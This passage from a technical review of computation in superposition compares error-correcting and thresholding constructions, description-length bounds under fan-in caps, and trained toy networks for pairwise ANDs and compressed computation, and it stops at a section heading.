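Hänni and colleagues instead place an error-correction layer after every AND layer. It outputs the same on-off features it receives, with less interference. Each feature connects to a random set of about √(*n*/*s*) neurons, with random signs. Each neuron adds up its readings of the features assigned to it, and a staircase function made of eight ReLUs rounds the sum to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. If the accumulated error is below 1/3, rounding removes it. Mistakes remain when three or more active features connect to the same neuron and push the sum outside this range, but this is rare.

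The AND layers also become more selective. Computing all pairs at every stage would soon produce more features than the next layer could take in, so each AND layer computes only about *m* chosen pairs. Each of these pairs gets its own random set of neurons, and each input connects to the sets of all the pairs it belongs to. Alternating the two kinds of layer, a network of width *n* can emulate circuits about *n*^(3/2) wide and of any polynomial depth, on nearly all inputs for which the circuit's own values stay sparse. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later extended the approach from single gates to whole small networks packed into a large one. It found that the number of small networks that fit depends on their total parameter count, not on how many neurons they have. (Apollo later corrected some of the mathematics without changing the main conclusions much.)

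Even with corrected features, many of the weights become nonzero. With *n* = 10,000 neurons, *m* = 20,000 features and *s* = 4, each feature's direction involves only 50 neurons, and each neuron uses only 100 features. But if the next correction layer has the same structure, each of its neurons adds up 100 read-offs with 50 entries each. Even after some entries cancel, more than a third of each neuron's 10,000 weights are nonzero.

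There is some weak evidence that trained networks correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2023 study of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in which small changes to the activations had little effect on the output.

### Approximate values or exact ones

The limit of *n*^(3/2) features comes from keeping approximate values between stages. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compare that design with one that restores exact on-off values. They prove that when the number of features *m* far exceeds the number of neurons *n*, every linear read-off matrix has an error of at least about 1/√*n* for some feature, even if only one feature is active. The correction layer can tolerate incoming errors of up to about *n*^(1/4)/√*m* when *s* is fixed. The unavoidable error stays below this only if *m* is below about *n*^(3/2). They describe this as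 the range in which the published design is guaranteed to work, not as a limit on other designs.

Thresholding requires much less accuracy. A cutoff of 1/2 recovers the exact set of active features whenever *s* times the largest overlap is below 1/2. Borobia and colleagues tested this on 65,536 random directions in 256 dimensions. With two features active, thresholding recovered the whole set in at least 95 per cent of trials, even though the linear read-offs had a typical error of 0.088 per feature. Adler and Shavit's constructions in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* apply a threshold after every stage and come within logarithmic factors of *n*² features.

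The choice between approximate and exact values may not explain the whole gap. Shi and colleagues note that such guarantees also depend on which functions the network has to compute and which resources one counts.

Computing an AND by thresholding still requires a neuron that depends on both inputs. A neuron can threshold the sum *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ even when no neuron in the layer below reads both inputs, but it then combines them itself, and its connections are capped too. Adding a second layer loosens the bound. With a cap of four in each layer, a second-layer neuron can depend on up to 16 inputs, and so on 120 pairs. For 100 inputs, this lowers the minimum from 825 neurons to 42 in the second layer, plus at least 25 in the first layer to read the inputs.

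## How far does a limit on total weights lower the number of features a network can compute?

In a network with a second layer, a neuron can depend on a pair of inputs even if no single neuron reads both, so counting pairs becomes less informative as networks get deeper. Adler and Shavit found a limit that holds at any depth by counting the bits needed to write down a network's parameters (its weights and biases).

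### Why a list of ANDs takes so many bits

Suppose a single architecture has to be able to compute any list of *m*′ pairwise ANDs, and its parameters determine which list it computes. Each output is the AND of a different pair, in the order listed. The same *m*′ pairs can be listed in *m*′! orders. Each order is a different function, so a network that never makes errors needs a different string of parameters for each.

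There are fewer than 2ᴮ strings shorter than *B* bits. Nearly all of the orders therefore need strings of about log₂(*m*′!) bits or more, which is of order *m*′ · log *m*′. For 1,000 ANDs this is about 8,530 bits, and fewer than one order in 1,000 can have a string more than ten bits shorter. (The numerical examples in this section are our own arithmetic.)

The proof makes no assumptions about the activation function, the wiring or whether the features are in superposition. Adler and Shavit prove the same bound for a network that only has to copy its input features to the outputs in an arbitrary order, so the bound comes mostly from the need to specify where each result goes, rather than from computing the ANDs.

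Trained networks make mistakes, so a second version of the theorem allows errors on a fraction ε of the test inputs, for any fixed ε below one half. Two lists that differ on only a few inputs could then share a parameter string. The proof avoids this by using only lists that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. A network with few enough errors is then closer to its own list than to any other, so its parameters still identify the list, as in an error-correcting code. At least ((1 − 2ε)*m*′)! orders are far enough apart. With 1,000 ANDs and errors on up to 10 per cent of the inputs, the minimum falls from 8,530 bits to about 6,570.

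Each test in this proof activates exactly the two inputs of one AND on the list. If the pairs were chosen at random instead, the correct answer could nearly always be zero, so a network that always outputs zero would pass.

Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to a whole family of tasks, and that a particular function can have a much shorter description. The universal AND layer from the previous section computes one fixed collection of ANDs, so it can be narrower than the bound would allow for an arbitrary list. The network needs additional weights to read a chosen list out of that collection, and those weights also count as parameters.

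The number of bits needed also depends on whether the outputs must come in a fixed order. If a network may give its outputs in any order, specifying which 1,000 of the 4,950 pairs among 100 inputs it computes takes about 3,590 bits. For unordered lists with errors, Adler and Shavit prove only that the number of bits must grow in proportion to *m*′.

### From bits to neurons

A network with a fixed number of layers, each with *n*² weights of *b* bits, has on the order of *b* · *n*² bits of parameters. To compute any list, it needs at least about *m*′ · log *m*′. If there are more features than neurons, log *m*′ is larger than log *n*, so for fixed *b* the number of features is at most of order

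*n*² / log *n*

This step requires limited precision, since a single weight with unlimited digits could encode any list.

If the number of active features is fixed, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with the number of neurons, *n*. Doubling *n* therefore roughly squares the number of features the layer can store, but only about quadruples the upper limit on the number it can compute.

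If fan-in is capped, however, storage can grow no faster than the number of connections, *n* · *c*, and the limit on computation has the same form.

### The ceiling under a fan-in cap

The theorem doesn't mention fan-in, but we can apply it by counting how much information a sparse layer holds. (The calculation is worked out here and is not a published result.) A neuron with *c* connections to a layer of *n* neurons can have them in C(*n*, *c*) different places, which is at most (*en*/*c*)ᶜ, where *e* ≈ 2.718. Recording the positions takes up to *c* · log₂(*en*/*c*) bits, and recording the values takes another *c* · *b*. The whole layer therefore carries at most

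*n* · *c* · (log₂(*en*/*c*) + *b*) bits

If *c* and *b* stay fixed while *n* grows, the term in brackets and log *m*′ on the other side of the bound both grow like log *n*, so they cancel. The upper bound on the number of features is then of order *n* · *c*, or *c* per neuron, instead of nearly *n* per neuron.

The table gives the ceilings for one layer of 4,096 neurons with 8-bit weights. It sets all unspecified constants to one, so comparisons between rows are more informative than the individual values.

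| Fan-in cap | Nonzero weights | Most features computed | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,384 | 22,000 | 5 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 71,000 | 17 |
| 64 | 262,144 | 227,000 | 56 |
| 256 | 1,048,576 | 724,000 | 177 |
| None | 16,777,216 | 5,960,000 | 1,456 |

Capping the fan-in at 16 leaves one in 256 of the weights and lowers the ceiling on the number of features by a factor of 84. The ceiling falls by a smaller factor than the number of weights because the position of a sparse weight also carries information. At a fan-in of 16, each weight can carry about 17 bits, compared with eight in a dense layer.

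Fixing the positions before training, as with the random channels of the expander autoencoders, removes this advantage. The positions then carry no information about the task, and the ceiling at a fan-in of 16 drops from 71,000 to about 35,000.

Adding neurons doesn't lower the ceiling if the total number of weights stays the same. A dense layer of 256 neurons also has 65,536 weights, with a ceiling of about 35,000 features. Spreading those weights over 4,096 neurons, with 16 well-chosen connections each, raises the ceiling to 71,000. Kong and colleagues cite such parameter bounds as background to their experiments with a fixed number of weights, covered in a later section. The bounds allow an improvement in the wider layer but don't predict one.

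All these figures are upper limits, and no known design comes close to the limit for a fan-in of 16. The limits also describe what an architecture could do with suitable parameters, whereas a trained model performs only one of the possible tasks. Adler and Shavit interpret their bound as a limit on how far one can sparsify a model without reducing the range of functions it can express. Shi and colleagues caution that before applying the bound to pruning a real model, one would have to show that the model's task fits the theorem.

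### Giving each result its own channel

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the upper limit for dense networks. It computes any list of *m*′ ANDs with on the order of √*m*′ · log *m*′ neurons, in a constant number of layers, when at most two inputs are active. Both the inputs and the results are in superposition.

Each AND on the list gets a feature channel, a random set of about log *m*′ neurons. The network connects both inputs of the AND to every neuron in the channel, and each neuron computes the AND with a bias of −1. The next step averages the neurons in each channel, so a false signal on a few of them has little effect. It writes the result into a new set of neurons for later layers, and a threshold then restores exact zeros and ones.

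In the universal AND layer, each input has its own random set of neurons, and the network computes an AND wherever two of these sets happen to overlap. With feature channels, the overlap is deliberate, and the layer uses neurons only for the ANDs it needs.

How well this works depends on feature influence, the number of outputs that an input affects. Suppose two inputs each take part in *t* ANDs. Each connects to about *t* · log *m*′ neurons, and by chance they share about *t*² · log *m*′/√*m*′ of them. If both inputs are active, the shared neurons produce false signals. As long as *t* is at most *m*′^(1/4), the inputs share at most about as many neurons as one channel contains, and these are scattered over many channels. With a million ANDs, an input can therefore take part in about 31 of them before the overlap exceeds the size of one channel.

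Adler and Shavit handle inputs whose influence exceeds the limit differently. There are at most 2*m*′^(3/4) of them, few enough for each to have its own random set of neurons, as in the universal AND layer. When an AND combines a high-influence input with a low-influence one, the low-influence input connects to some of the high-influence input's neurons. An input that takes part in more than √*m*′ ANDs gets input neurons that it shares with no other feature. Two such inputs would together activate so many neurons that an extra neuron has to detect the combination and switch off that part of the circuit, while another part computes their AND.

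Allowing more than two active inputs takes many more neurons. For *s* active inputs, Adler and Shavit run many copies of the network, each with a random selection of the inputs, so that every pair of active inputs appears in at least one copy without any other active input. This multiplies the number of neurons by about *s* · 2ˢ · log *m*. With 20 active inputs, *s* · 2ˢ alone is about 21 million.

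### How many connections the channels use

Each neuron belongs to about √*m*′ channels, so it takes input from up to about 2√*m*′ features, a small share of the total. *Compressed Computation* remarks that constructions of this kind generally rely on sparse weights to keep irrelevant inputs from interfering with each neuron.

The physical weights are not sparse, though, because each input feature is spread over several neurons, as in the error-correction design. Adler and Shavit model each weight as a fixed amount times a random count that averages one. The count is zero about 37 per cent of the time, so each neuron connects to nearly two thirds of the previous layer.

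A fan-in cap would therefore be a serious problem for this design. If every input and every channel uses *r* neurons, a neuron needs 2*r* connections to read the two inputs of one AND. Each AND needs *r* such neurons, so it uses 2*r*² connections. A layer of *n* neurons with *c* connections each can compute at most *n* · *c*/(2*r*²) ANDs, which is more than *n* only if *c* is larger than 2*r*². With *r* = 12, the fan-in must be above 288.

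Like the ceiling, this number of ANDs is proportional to *n* · *c*, but it is much smaller. For 4,096 neurons with a fan-in of 288, the ceiling is about 800,000 features, and the channels would provide 4,096. A neuron could use fewer connections by reading each input from only some of the neurons that represent it, but this would increase interference.

### Channels in trained networks

Even if a network could use channels, training might not find them. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for channels in small, densely connected networks. One network had 16 on-off inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. It had to compute whether at least one of eight ANDs was true, with each input belonging to exactly one AND.

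Among the hidden neurons with a positive weight to the output, the two inputs of each AND had nearly identical weights, as the channel design predicts. Three of the ANDs had positive weights on six, four and five neurons. The channels overlapped, and one neuron responded to four different ANDs. Two inputs from different ANDs could therefore activate the neurons their channels shared. One such pair shared two neurons, compared with six for a true AND.

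In neurons with a negative weight to the output, the two inputs of an AND tended to have weights of opposite sign, so they cancelled when both were active. An input active without its partner produced a signal against a positive answer. When the network had enough training data to learn the task, the weights followed the formula so closely that Adler and colleagues could usually reconstruct the formula by matching each input to the one with the most similar absolute weights.

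The network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so it could have used a separate neuron for each AND. The example is therefore evidence for channels but not for computation in superposition. Adler and colleagues suspect that training finds overlapping channels because there are many more ways to arrange them.

A larger set of experiments tested how many channels fit. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and the formulas contained 2 to 64 ANDs of four inputs each. For each AND, the researchers counted the neurons that had a positive output weight and positive weights from all four inputs. These neurons were more common than in random matrices with the same proportions of positive weights.

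About half the neurons had positive output weights, and about half of their input weights were positive. With *n* neurons, ℓ inputs and *k* ANDs, this leaves room for an average of about

*n* · ℓ / (16*k*)

suitable neurons per AND. For 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 ANDs, the formula gives two, which is almost exactly what the trained network had. Errors began to appear when the average fell to somewhere between 1.5 and 2, around the point where the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. Adler and colleagues found no sign that the networks had another method to fall back on. They note that networks can handle many more ANDs when each has only two inputs, because the patterns can then overlap more.

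We can extend the count to a fan-in cap of *c*, although these experiments didn't include one. In the dense networks, the negative weights separate the inputs of different ANDs, and missing connections could do the same. If all the remaining weights of the neurons with positive output weights are positive, the average becomes *n* · *c*/(8*k*). For the network with 32 inputs, a cap of 16 would leave the average unchanged, and a cap of eight would halve it. A moderate cap might not reduce the number of ANDs here, but a tight one should reduce it roughly in proportion to *c*.

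### Packing whole circuits into one network

The number of small networks that fit into a large one also depends on their total parameter count. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) estimated that the large network needs as many parameters as the small ones combined, multiplied by about the number active at once, ignoring logarithmic factors. They doubted that any other construction could use fewer parameters than the small networks have in total because, as in the description-length bound, each operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify.

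Their original design let errors grow too much from layer to layer. The 2025 correction, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, fixes this partly by changing which small networks overlap at each layer. If the small networks have *d* neurons per layer and *s* of them are active at once, the number that fit is about

*T* ≈ *n*² / (*s*² · *d*²)

up to logarithms. This is again quadratic in *n*, not exponential as for storage.

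The difference comes from the weights of inactive networks. An inactive network has no activations to cause interference, but its weights remain in the large matrix and pass on any noise that reaches them. For example, a large network with 4,096 neurons per layer might contain 10,000 small networks with four neurons per layer, with two of the small networks active. The active networks leak an error of about √(*sd*/*n*) = 0.04 into each inactive one. In the next layer, the combined weights of the inactive networks multiply this error by about √(*Td*/*n*) = 3.1, so an error of about 0.14 returns to the active networks. If nothing stopped the noise, it would grow by a factor of about 3.1 at every layer.

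The ReLU removes most of this noise. The small networks must tolerate a little noise when inactive, so that a neuron connected only to inactive networks outputs zero. Noise can then spread only through neurons that an active network uses. This works only if each small network uses a small fraction of the neurons, because any neuron that passes a signal also passes noise. *Circuits in Superposition 2* tentatively predicts that trained networks do the same.

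One of the paper's authors has some early evidence from small models with a single layer of computation. Circuits in these models did not connect sparsely to the neurons, but they did when the author added noise to the inputs to imitate the interference in a deeper network. The author describes the experiment as unfinished, and the squared-error loss may have been a poor choice for encouraging superposition.

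This argument favours few neurons per circuit, but it doesn't guarantee a small fan-in. If the large network spreads each small neuron over *r* of its own, a neuron in the large network needs up to *T* · *d*² · *r*²/*n* connections. With the numbers above and *r* = 5, that is about 980. Under a cap, the small networks can have more neurons than the large one only if *c* exceeds *d* · *r*², which is 100 here. (This extension to capped fan-in is also worked out here.)

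Lowering *r* saves connections but makes the worst errors larger, and *r* can't be raised much. *Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up with hand-written weights, reports that its authors couldn't spread the signals that mark a small network as active any further without letting some pairs overlap in more than one neuron.

### Depth in place of fan-in

A network can also get around a fan-in cap by using more layers. Adler and Shavit compute the AND of *k* inputs as a binary tree of pairwise ANDs, whose depth grows only with log *k*. An AND of 16 inputs, for example, takes 15 pairwise ANDs in four levels, and no step combines more than two features.

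More generally, with a fan-in cap of *c* in every layer, a neuron after *L* layers can depend on up to *c*ᴸ inputs. A neuron can therefore depend on all 4,096 neurons of the first layer after three layers if the fan-in is 16, or after 12 layers if it is two.

The intermediate results also take up neurons, and treating every step of the tree as a separate output would multiply the number of neurons by about *k*. Adler and Shavit avoid most of this increase because each level has half as many results as the one before, and because their design for many active inputs already contains the copies that the tree needs. But that design needs a very large number of neurons when many inputs are active, and an AND of *k* inputs is only useful if *k* of them can be active together.

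Depth is a good substitute for many connections per neuron when the function breaks down into small steps. For example, three layers of 256, 16 and 1 neurons, with 16 inputs per neuron, can replace a dense neuron that adds up 4,096 inputs. Suitable biases keep the ReLUs from cutting off negative partial sums. This takes 273 neurons instead of one, but only 7 per cent more weights.

Replacing a whole dense layer is much harder, because each neuron weights the inputs differently and the partial sums computed for one are generally of no use to the others. Replacing each neuron separately would take about 1.1 million neurons. The description-length bound also limits any more efficient arrangement. With 8-bit weights, a dense layer of 4,096 neurons can carry up to about 134 million bits, while a layer of the same width with a fan-in of 16 can carry at most 1.14 million. A capped network would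 therefore need at least 118 such layers to match the dense layer's maximum.

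## Do trained toy networks compute with dense wiring, and do they need it?

Most of the circuits so far have weights that researchers chose by hand or drew at random. Training found a different solution on the universal AND task. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas found that small trained networks connected every neuron to every input, whereas Hänni and colleagues connected each neuron to a sparse random group of inputs. This doesn't prove that the task needs dense wiring, because training can produce dense wiring for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

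### A network trained on every AND

Newgas mostly used 100 on-off inputs that were not in superposition, with exactly three active at a time, and one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons. A second set of trained weights reads off the AND of each pair of inputs from those neurons. This second set has about ten million weights, so only neurons are scarce.

With three active inputs, 4,656 of the 4,950 pairs have neither input active, and only three pairs have both. A network that always output zero would be right for almost every pair. Newgas therefore weighted the loss so that the groups of pairs with zero, one and two active inputs counted equally. Training also used weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

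Each neuron's incoming weights ended up close to one of two values, typically 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which value. Since neither value is near zero, every neuron depends on all 100 inputs, and the read-off for every pair uses every neuron. The same circuit appeared at almost every layer width. The network didn't give each pair its own neuron even when it had 4,950 neurons, which was enough to do so.

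The circuit did depend on feature sparsity. When about ten or more inputs were active, training often produced roughly 0.4(*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ) instead of an AND, especially if there were no more neurons than inputs. The least-squares coefficient for this sum is 0.4 if the three cases (neither, one or both inputs active) count equally and there is no constant term.

### How four classes of neuron make an AND

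The two weight values divide the neurons into four classes for any pair of inputs. Class A has the positive weight on both inputs, B1 only on the first, B2 only on the second, and C on neither. The table gives each class's outputs with a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off.

| Class | Neither input active | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
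| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four times (A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND because the ReLU sets the negative sums in classes B1, B2 and C to zero. Without the ReLU, the four classes would cancel in every column.

A neuron in class A for one pair may be in class C for another, so each neuron can serve all 4,950 pairs. Of 1,000 neurons, about 562 are in class A for a given pair, 188 in each B class and 62 in class C. The read-off averages within each class, so neurons in class C, the smallest class, get the largest individual weights, as Newgas observed in the trained networks.

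Other active inputs add noise by shifting each neuron's sum up or down, depending on its weights for them. These shifts cancel only on average. With the typical weights above and three active inputs, we calculated an error of about 0.11 for a pair with neither input active, 0.06 with one active and 0.02 with both active.

The layer can work without two-valued weights. When Newgas froze the incoming weights at random values and trained only the read-off, a similar pattern of read-off weights appeared, and the trained two-valued weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor. This fits the proof by Hänni and colleagues that dense Gaussian weights make every AND readable. Most of what the layer can do therefore comes from its many different dense neurons, which are there before training.

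### Is the dense circuit more accurate?

Newgas argues that training favors the dense circuit because its read-offs are less noisy than the sparse construction's. Newgas estimates the variance of a read-off by treating the contribution of the other active inputs as random noise that is independent across neurons.

In the sparse construction, the read-off for a pair averages only the neurons connected to both inputs, which gives a variance of order

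*s* / (√*n* · log²*m*)

The dense circuit averages over all *n* neurons, but it has to take differences between classes. As more inputs become active, the classes become harder to tell apart and the read-off needs larger weights, which adds a factor of *s*. Its variance is of order

*s*² / *n*

The dense circuit therefore has lower variance if *s* grows more slowly than √*n*/log²*m*, which is an advantage in large layers with few active inputs.

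At the size of the experiment it isn't. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, √*n*/log²*m* is about 1.5, and *s* is 3, so the condition fails even before we include constants. Including them makes the result more lopsided. Newgas's formulas give the dense circuit a variance of about 0.094 and the sparse construction about 0.0015, leaving out a factor for the effect of the ReLU that the argument takes to be the same for both. (We put the numbers into the formulas; the paper gives only the orders of growth.)

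By these formulas, with 100 inputs and three active, the dense circuit would need about 470,000 neurons to have the lower variance, nearly a hundred times as many as one neuron per pair. With a million inputs, it would need about 38 million neurons, far fewer than the 500 billion pairs, so the argument could matter at that scale.

The formulas don't imply that training should have found the sparse construction either. Variance measures how much a read-off scatters around its average, and at this size the sparse construction's average is wrong, as noted earlier. The nominally sparse circuit therefore fails because of an error that variance doesn't measure, while the dense circuit works.

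### The same task with twelve connections per neuron

A fairer comparison is with a sparse layer designed for this size. The inversive plane from the universal AND section has 122 inputs and 1,342 neurons, each connected to 12 inputs. If we drop 22 inputs, every pair of the remaining 100 still shares 12 neurons, and the average fan-in falls to just under ten. With three active inputs, the largest possible read-off error is 0.083.

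A dense two-valued circuit with 1,342 neurons has a typical error of about 0.10 for pairs with neither input active, and its worst errors are several times larger. The sparse layer is therefore at least as accurate with about 13,200 incoming connections instead of 134,200, so the task doesn't need dense wiring at this size. This comparison is also our own arithmetic.

It does at other sizes, because an error below 1/4 requires a fan-in of about *m*/√*n*. With 1,000 neurons, the required fan-in is only four for 100 inputs but more than 300 for 10,000 inputs. Newgas's settings are an easy case for sparse wiring because the layer has ten times as many neurons as inputs.

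### Weight decay as another cause

Newgas gives a second reason for dense wiring, unrelated to accuracy. Weight decay penalises squared weights, so it favours many small weights over a few large ones. A read-off that takes its signal from one neuron with a weight of 1 has a penalty of 1. If it takes a quarter of the signal from each of four neurons, the penalty is 4 × (1/4)², or 1/4.

The saving is that large only if the four neurons would exist anyway. If each also needs its own incoming weights, those add to the penalty. In a ReLU layer, shrinking a neuron's incoming weights and enlarging its outgoing weights by the same factor doesn't change the output, and training with weight decay tends to balance the sizes of the two. Once they are balanced, splitting a neuron's work between copies of it doesn't change the total penalty.

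Sharing neurons between pairs lowers the weight-decay penalty. We estimated the total penalty for three ways of computing all 4,950 ANDs, counting both sets of weights but not biases. Compared with the dense circuit, the penalty is about 3.2 times as large with one neuron per pair, but only about 8 per cent larger with at most 12 inputs per neuron. Weight decay is therefore a good explanation for why the network didn't use a separate neuron for each pair, but a weak one for why it didn't use only a dozen inputs per neuron.

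It may matter more that training starts with random weights on every connection. Weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so weights shrink more slowly as they approach zero. By contrast, the penalty in *Incidental polysemanticity* shrank all weights by the same amount and left each feature with a single connection. Gradient descent is also unlikely to find a precise combinatorial design, whereas almost any dense random layer already works. Newgas didn't train the network without weight decay or with a penalty that removes connections, so these explanations remain untested.

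### Connections that serve no purpose

Some connections in a trained network exist only because features share dimensions. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights and study them in the toy autoencoder from the storage section. They treat the autoencoder as a set of circuits that each copy one feature. With 100 features and 20 hidden units, *W*ᵀ*W* contains 10,000 virtual weights, but copying the features requires only the 100 that connect each feature to itself.

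They consider two ways of defining interference weights. In the first, interference is what remains after subtracting the weights that an ideal network without superposition would have. The second removes a single virtual weight and measures the change in the loss. Removing a useful weight raises the loss, while removing an interference weight lowers it or barely changes it. When they trained the model twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other.

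In this first model, one could roughly separate the useful weights from the interference weights by size. Olah and colleagues then built a harder case with 128 features in 16 dimensions, where the network has to apply a sparse random matrix to the features instead of copying them. There the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would remove some useful ones and keep some interference. They describe all these results as preliminary and ask readers to hold them with low confidence.

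Interference weights can make a network look more densely connected than its task requires. But they don't explain the dense wiring in Newgas's circuit, because its inputs are not in superposition. Each incoming weight connects one input to one neuron, and the read-offs use both the positive and the negative values.

A fan-in cap also could not remove interference weights one at a time, because the autoencoder's 10,000 virtual weights come from 2,000 physical ones. Deleting a physical weight between a feature and a hidden unit changes that feature's overlap with every other feature connected to the same unit, including overlaps that were cancelling each other.

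### Does the compressed-computation model compute in superposition?

A 2025 dispute concerns another small network, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* as a test case for interpretability methods. Its 50 neurons have to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. A fixed random matrix places the features in 1,000 channels, and a residual connection carries the input past the neurons to the output. The trained network had a lower loss than one that computes the ReLU of 50 features perfectly and ignores the others. Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that the trained network computed more functions than it had neurons.

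Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to something else. Random directions in 1,000 channels are not exactly perpendicular, so the residual connection leaks a little of each feature into the outputs of the others, and the neurons can lower the loss by correcting the leaks. The task is equivalent to fitting

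*y* = ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*

where the matrix *M* describes the mixing. When they set *M* to zero, the advantage over the simple network vanished. It also vanished when they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without.

Shi and colleagues add that the advantage was largest when the typical entry of *M* was about 0.03, roughly the typical overlap of two random directions in 1,000 channels. They note that the published curves come from single runs without error bars, and that nobody has fully worked out how the network uses the mixing. Still, the network no longer counts as a trained example of computation in superposition, because a lower loss than the obvious baseline turned out not to be enough evidence.

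### A sparser code under a different loss

In a follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found a version of the model that does seem to compute in superposition, and its wiring is far from uniform. They removed the residual connection and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error. Squared error treats one error of 1 and four errors of 1/2 as equally bad. With fourth powers, the single large error counts four times as much as the four smaller ones combined, so ignoring half the features is penalized much more heavily.

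Under squared error, their network still computed 50 features and ignored 50. With every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each feature had large positive weights of around 0.34 to between five and seven neurons, and each neuron had such weights from 10 to 12 features. The remaining weights were around −0.02, so the fan-in was technically still 100, but the large weights accounted for about 97 per cent of the total squared weight.

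Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether these groups of neurons identify the features by placing the activations that one feature produced on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature then had the largest output. The network's outputs were only about 81 per cent of the correct value, which reduces the leakage into inactive features.

They also designed networks by hand, giving each feature five large weights. Each network used only three fitted numbers: the large weight, the small weight and the scale of the read-off. The table gives their losses relative to the trained network's.

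| Network | Fourth-power loss |
|---|---|
| Trained | 1.00 |
| Designed, every neuron shared equally, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| The trained network's own groups, three fitted numbers | 1.13 |
| Random groups, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Designed, every neuron shared equally, overlaps left to chance | 1.67 |
| Random groups, overlaps left to chance | 1.90 |
| 50 features computed, 50 ignored | about 28 |

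A loss of 1.12 corresponds to errors about 3 per cent larger, because the loss grows with the fourth power of the error. This is the closest published experiment to a fan-in cap in this setting. The best design gives each neuron exactly ten large inputs and performs almost as well as free training. But the designs keep the small negative weights, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't report what happens if these are set to exactly zero.

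The counting bound for storage suggests why about five neurons per feature works well. With 50 neurons, at most 122 features can have five neurons each without any two sharing more than one. With six neurons each, the limit is 81, so 100 features would have to include pairs that overlap more. (The bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that such an arrangement of 100 features exists.)

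Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and found the same difference between the two losses at widths from 50 to 400 neurons. They calculated how many features can be active at once before a weighted sum and a threshold can no longer reliably detect every feature. For 400 features on 200 neurons, the number was eight after training with the fourth-power loss, six for untrained random weights and one after training with squared error. Training only the read-off and keeping the random incoming weights gave five.

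If those networks learned codes like the ones Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found, mostly sparse wiring can do better than dense random wiring with the same number of neurons. But the advantage shrank as the networks grew, from 42 per cent at 50 neurons to 18 per cent at 400. Borobia and colleagues couldn't tell whether it shrank because of a real limit or because they trained every size for the same number of steps.

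Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, found sparse codes on a third task. The network receives a few active tokens out of a large vocabulary and has to give each of them equal probability. It learned to assign every token a small, random-looking set of neurons, and treated a token as active if all of its neurons were active. Like a Bloom filter, a data structure that tests membership the same way, the network occasionally mistakes an inactive token for an active one because other tokens have activated all of its neurons. Gibson used AdamW, a training method that applies weight decay by default, so weight decay doesn't always lead to evenly spread wiring.

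Universal AND requires a neuron to combine particular pairs of inputs, but neither of these tasks does. The ReLU of a feature depends on that feature alone. So we can't conclude from these tasks that a network trained on ANDs would work with ten inputs per neuron.

### A shortcut that depends on high fan-in

Some solutions do rely on neurons connected to every input. The post *Computation in superposition* describes networks trained to recognise eight valid pairs of first and last names. Some trained neurons gave each first name a distinct score and its matching last name the opposite score, so only valid pairs sum to zero. Two neurons, one for positive sums and one for negative sums, can detect every mismatch, however many names there are. Adler and colleagues' small networks similarly gave opposite weights to the two inputs of an AND.

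A fan-in cap makes this shortcut much more expensive. With *N* pairs of names and at most *c* inputs per neuron, each two-neuron detector can cover only *c*/2 pairs, so the network needs about 4*N*/*c* neurons instead of two. For 1,000 pairs and a cap of 20, that is 200 neurons. (The extension to a cap is our own.)

The shortcut works only if no name belongs to two pairs, it needs more precise scores as the list grows, and its two neurons indicate only whether a pair is valid, not which pair it is. It isn't computation in superposition, since two neurons produce a single answer. Still, high fan-in saves neurons here, and training finds the solution that uses it.

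### Experiments that vary the fan-in

Neuroscientists have varied the number of inputs per neuron in models of the cerebellum, whose granule cells receive about four excitatory inputs each. In *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, a simple classifier learned random categories faster from a layer of model granule cells with four inputs each than from the raw input. With 16 inputs per cell, it learned more slowly than from the raw input. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* found that a small number of inputs was best across all the tasks it considered, and that sparse wiring performed nearly as well as full connectivity.

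Using an earlier model, *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding* found that two to seven inputs per neuron preserved all the information over the widest range of input activity while making the activations sparser. These results are evidence that a layer can be useful with very few connections per neuron. But granule cells far outnumber their inputs, so such a layer has no shortage of neurons.

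No published experiment seems to train a network on universal AND under a fan-in cap. Gao and colleagues train language models with few connections per neuron, but nobody knows those models' features in advance. Kong and colleagues change the number of neurons along with the wiring. A direct test would repeat Newgas's training with 1,000 neurons and caps such as 3, 4, 8 and 12. At a cap of 3, the neurons can cover at most 3,000 of the 4,950 pairs, so at least 1,950 read-offs would have to be wrong by 1/4 or more on some inputs. At a cap of 12, the counting bounds are easily met. If the network still had a much higher loss at that cap than with dense wiring, the obstacle would probably be training rather than the number of connections.

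## What happens when the same number of weights is spread over more neurons?

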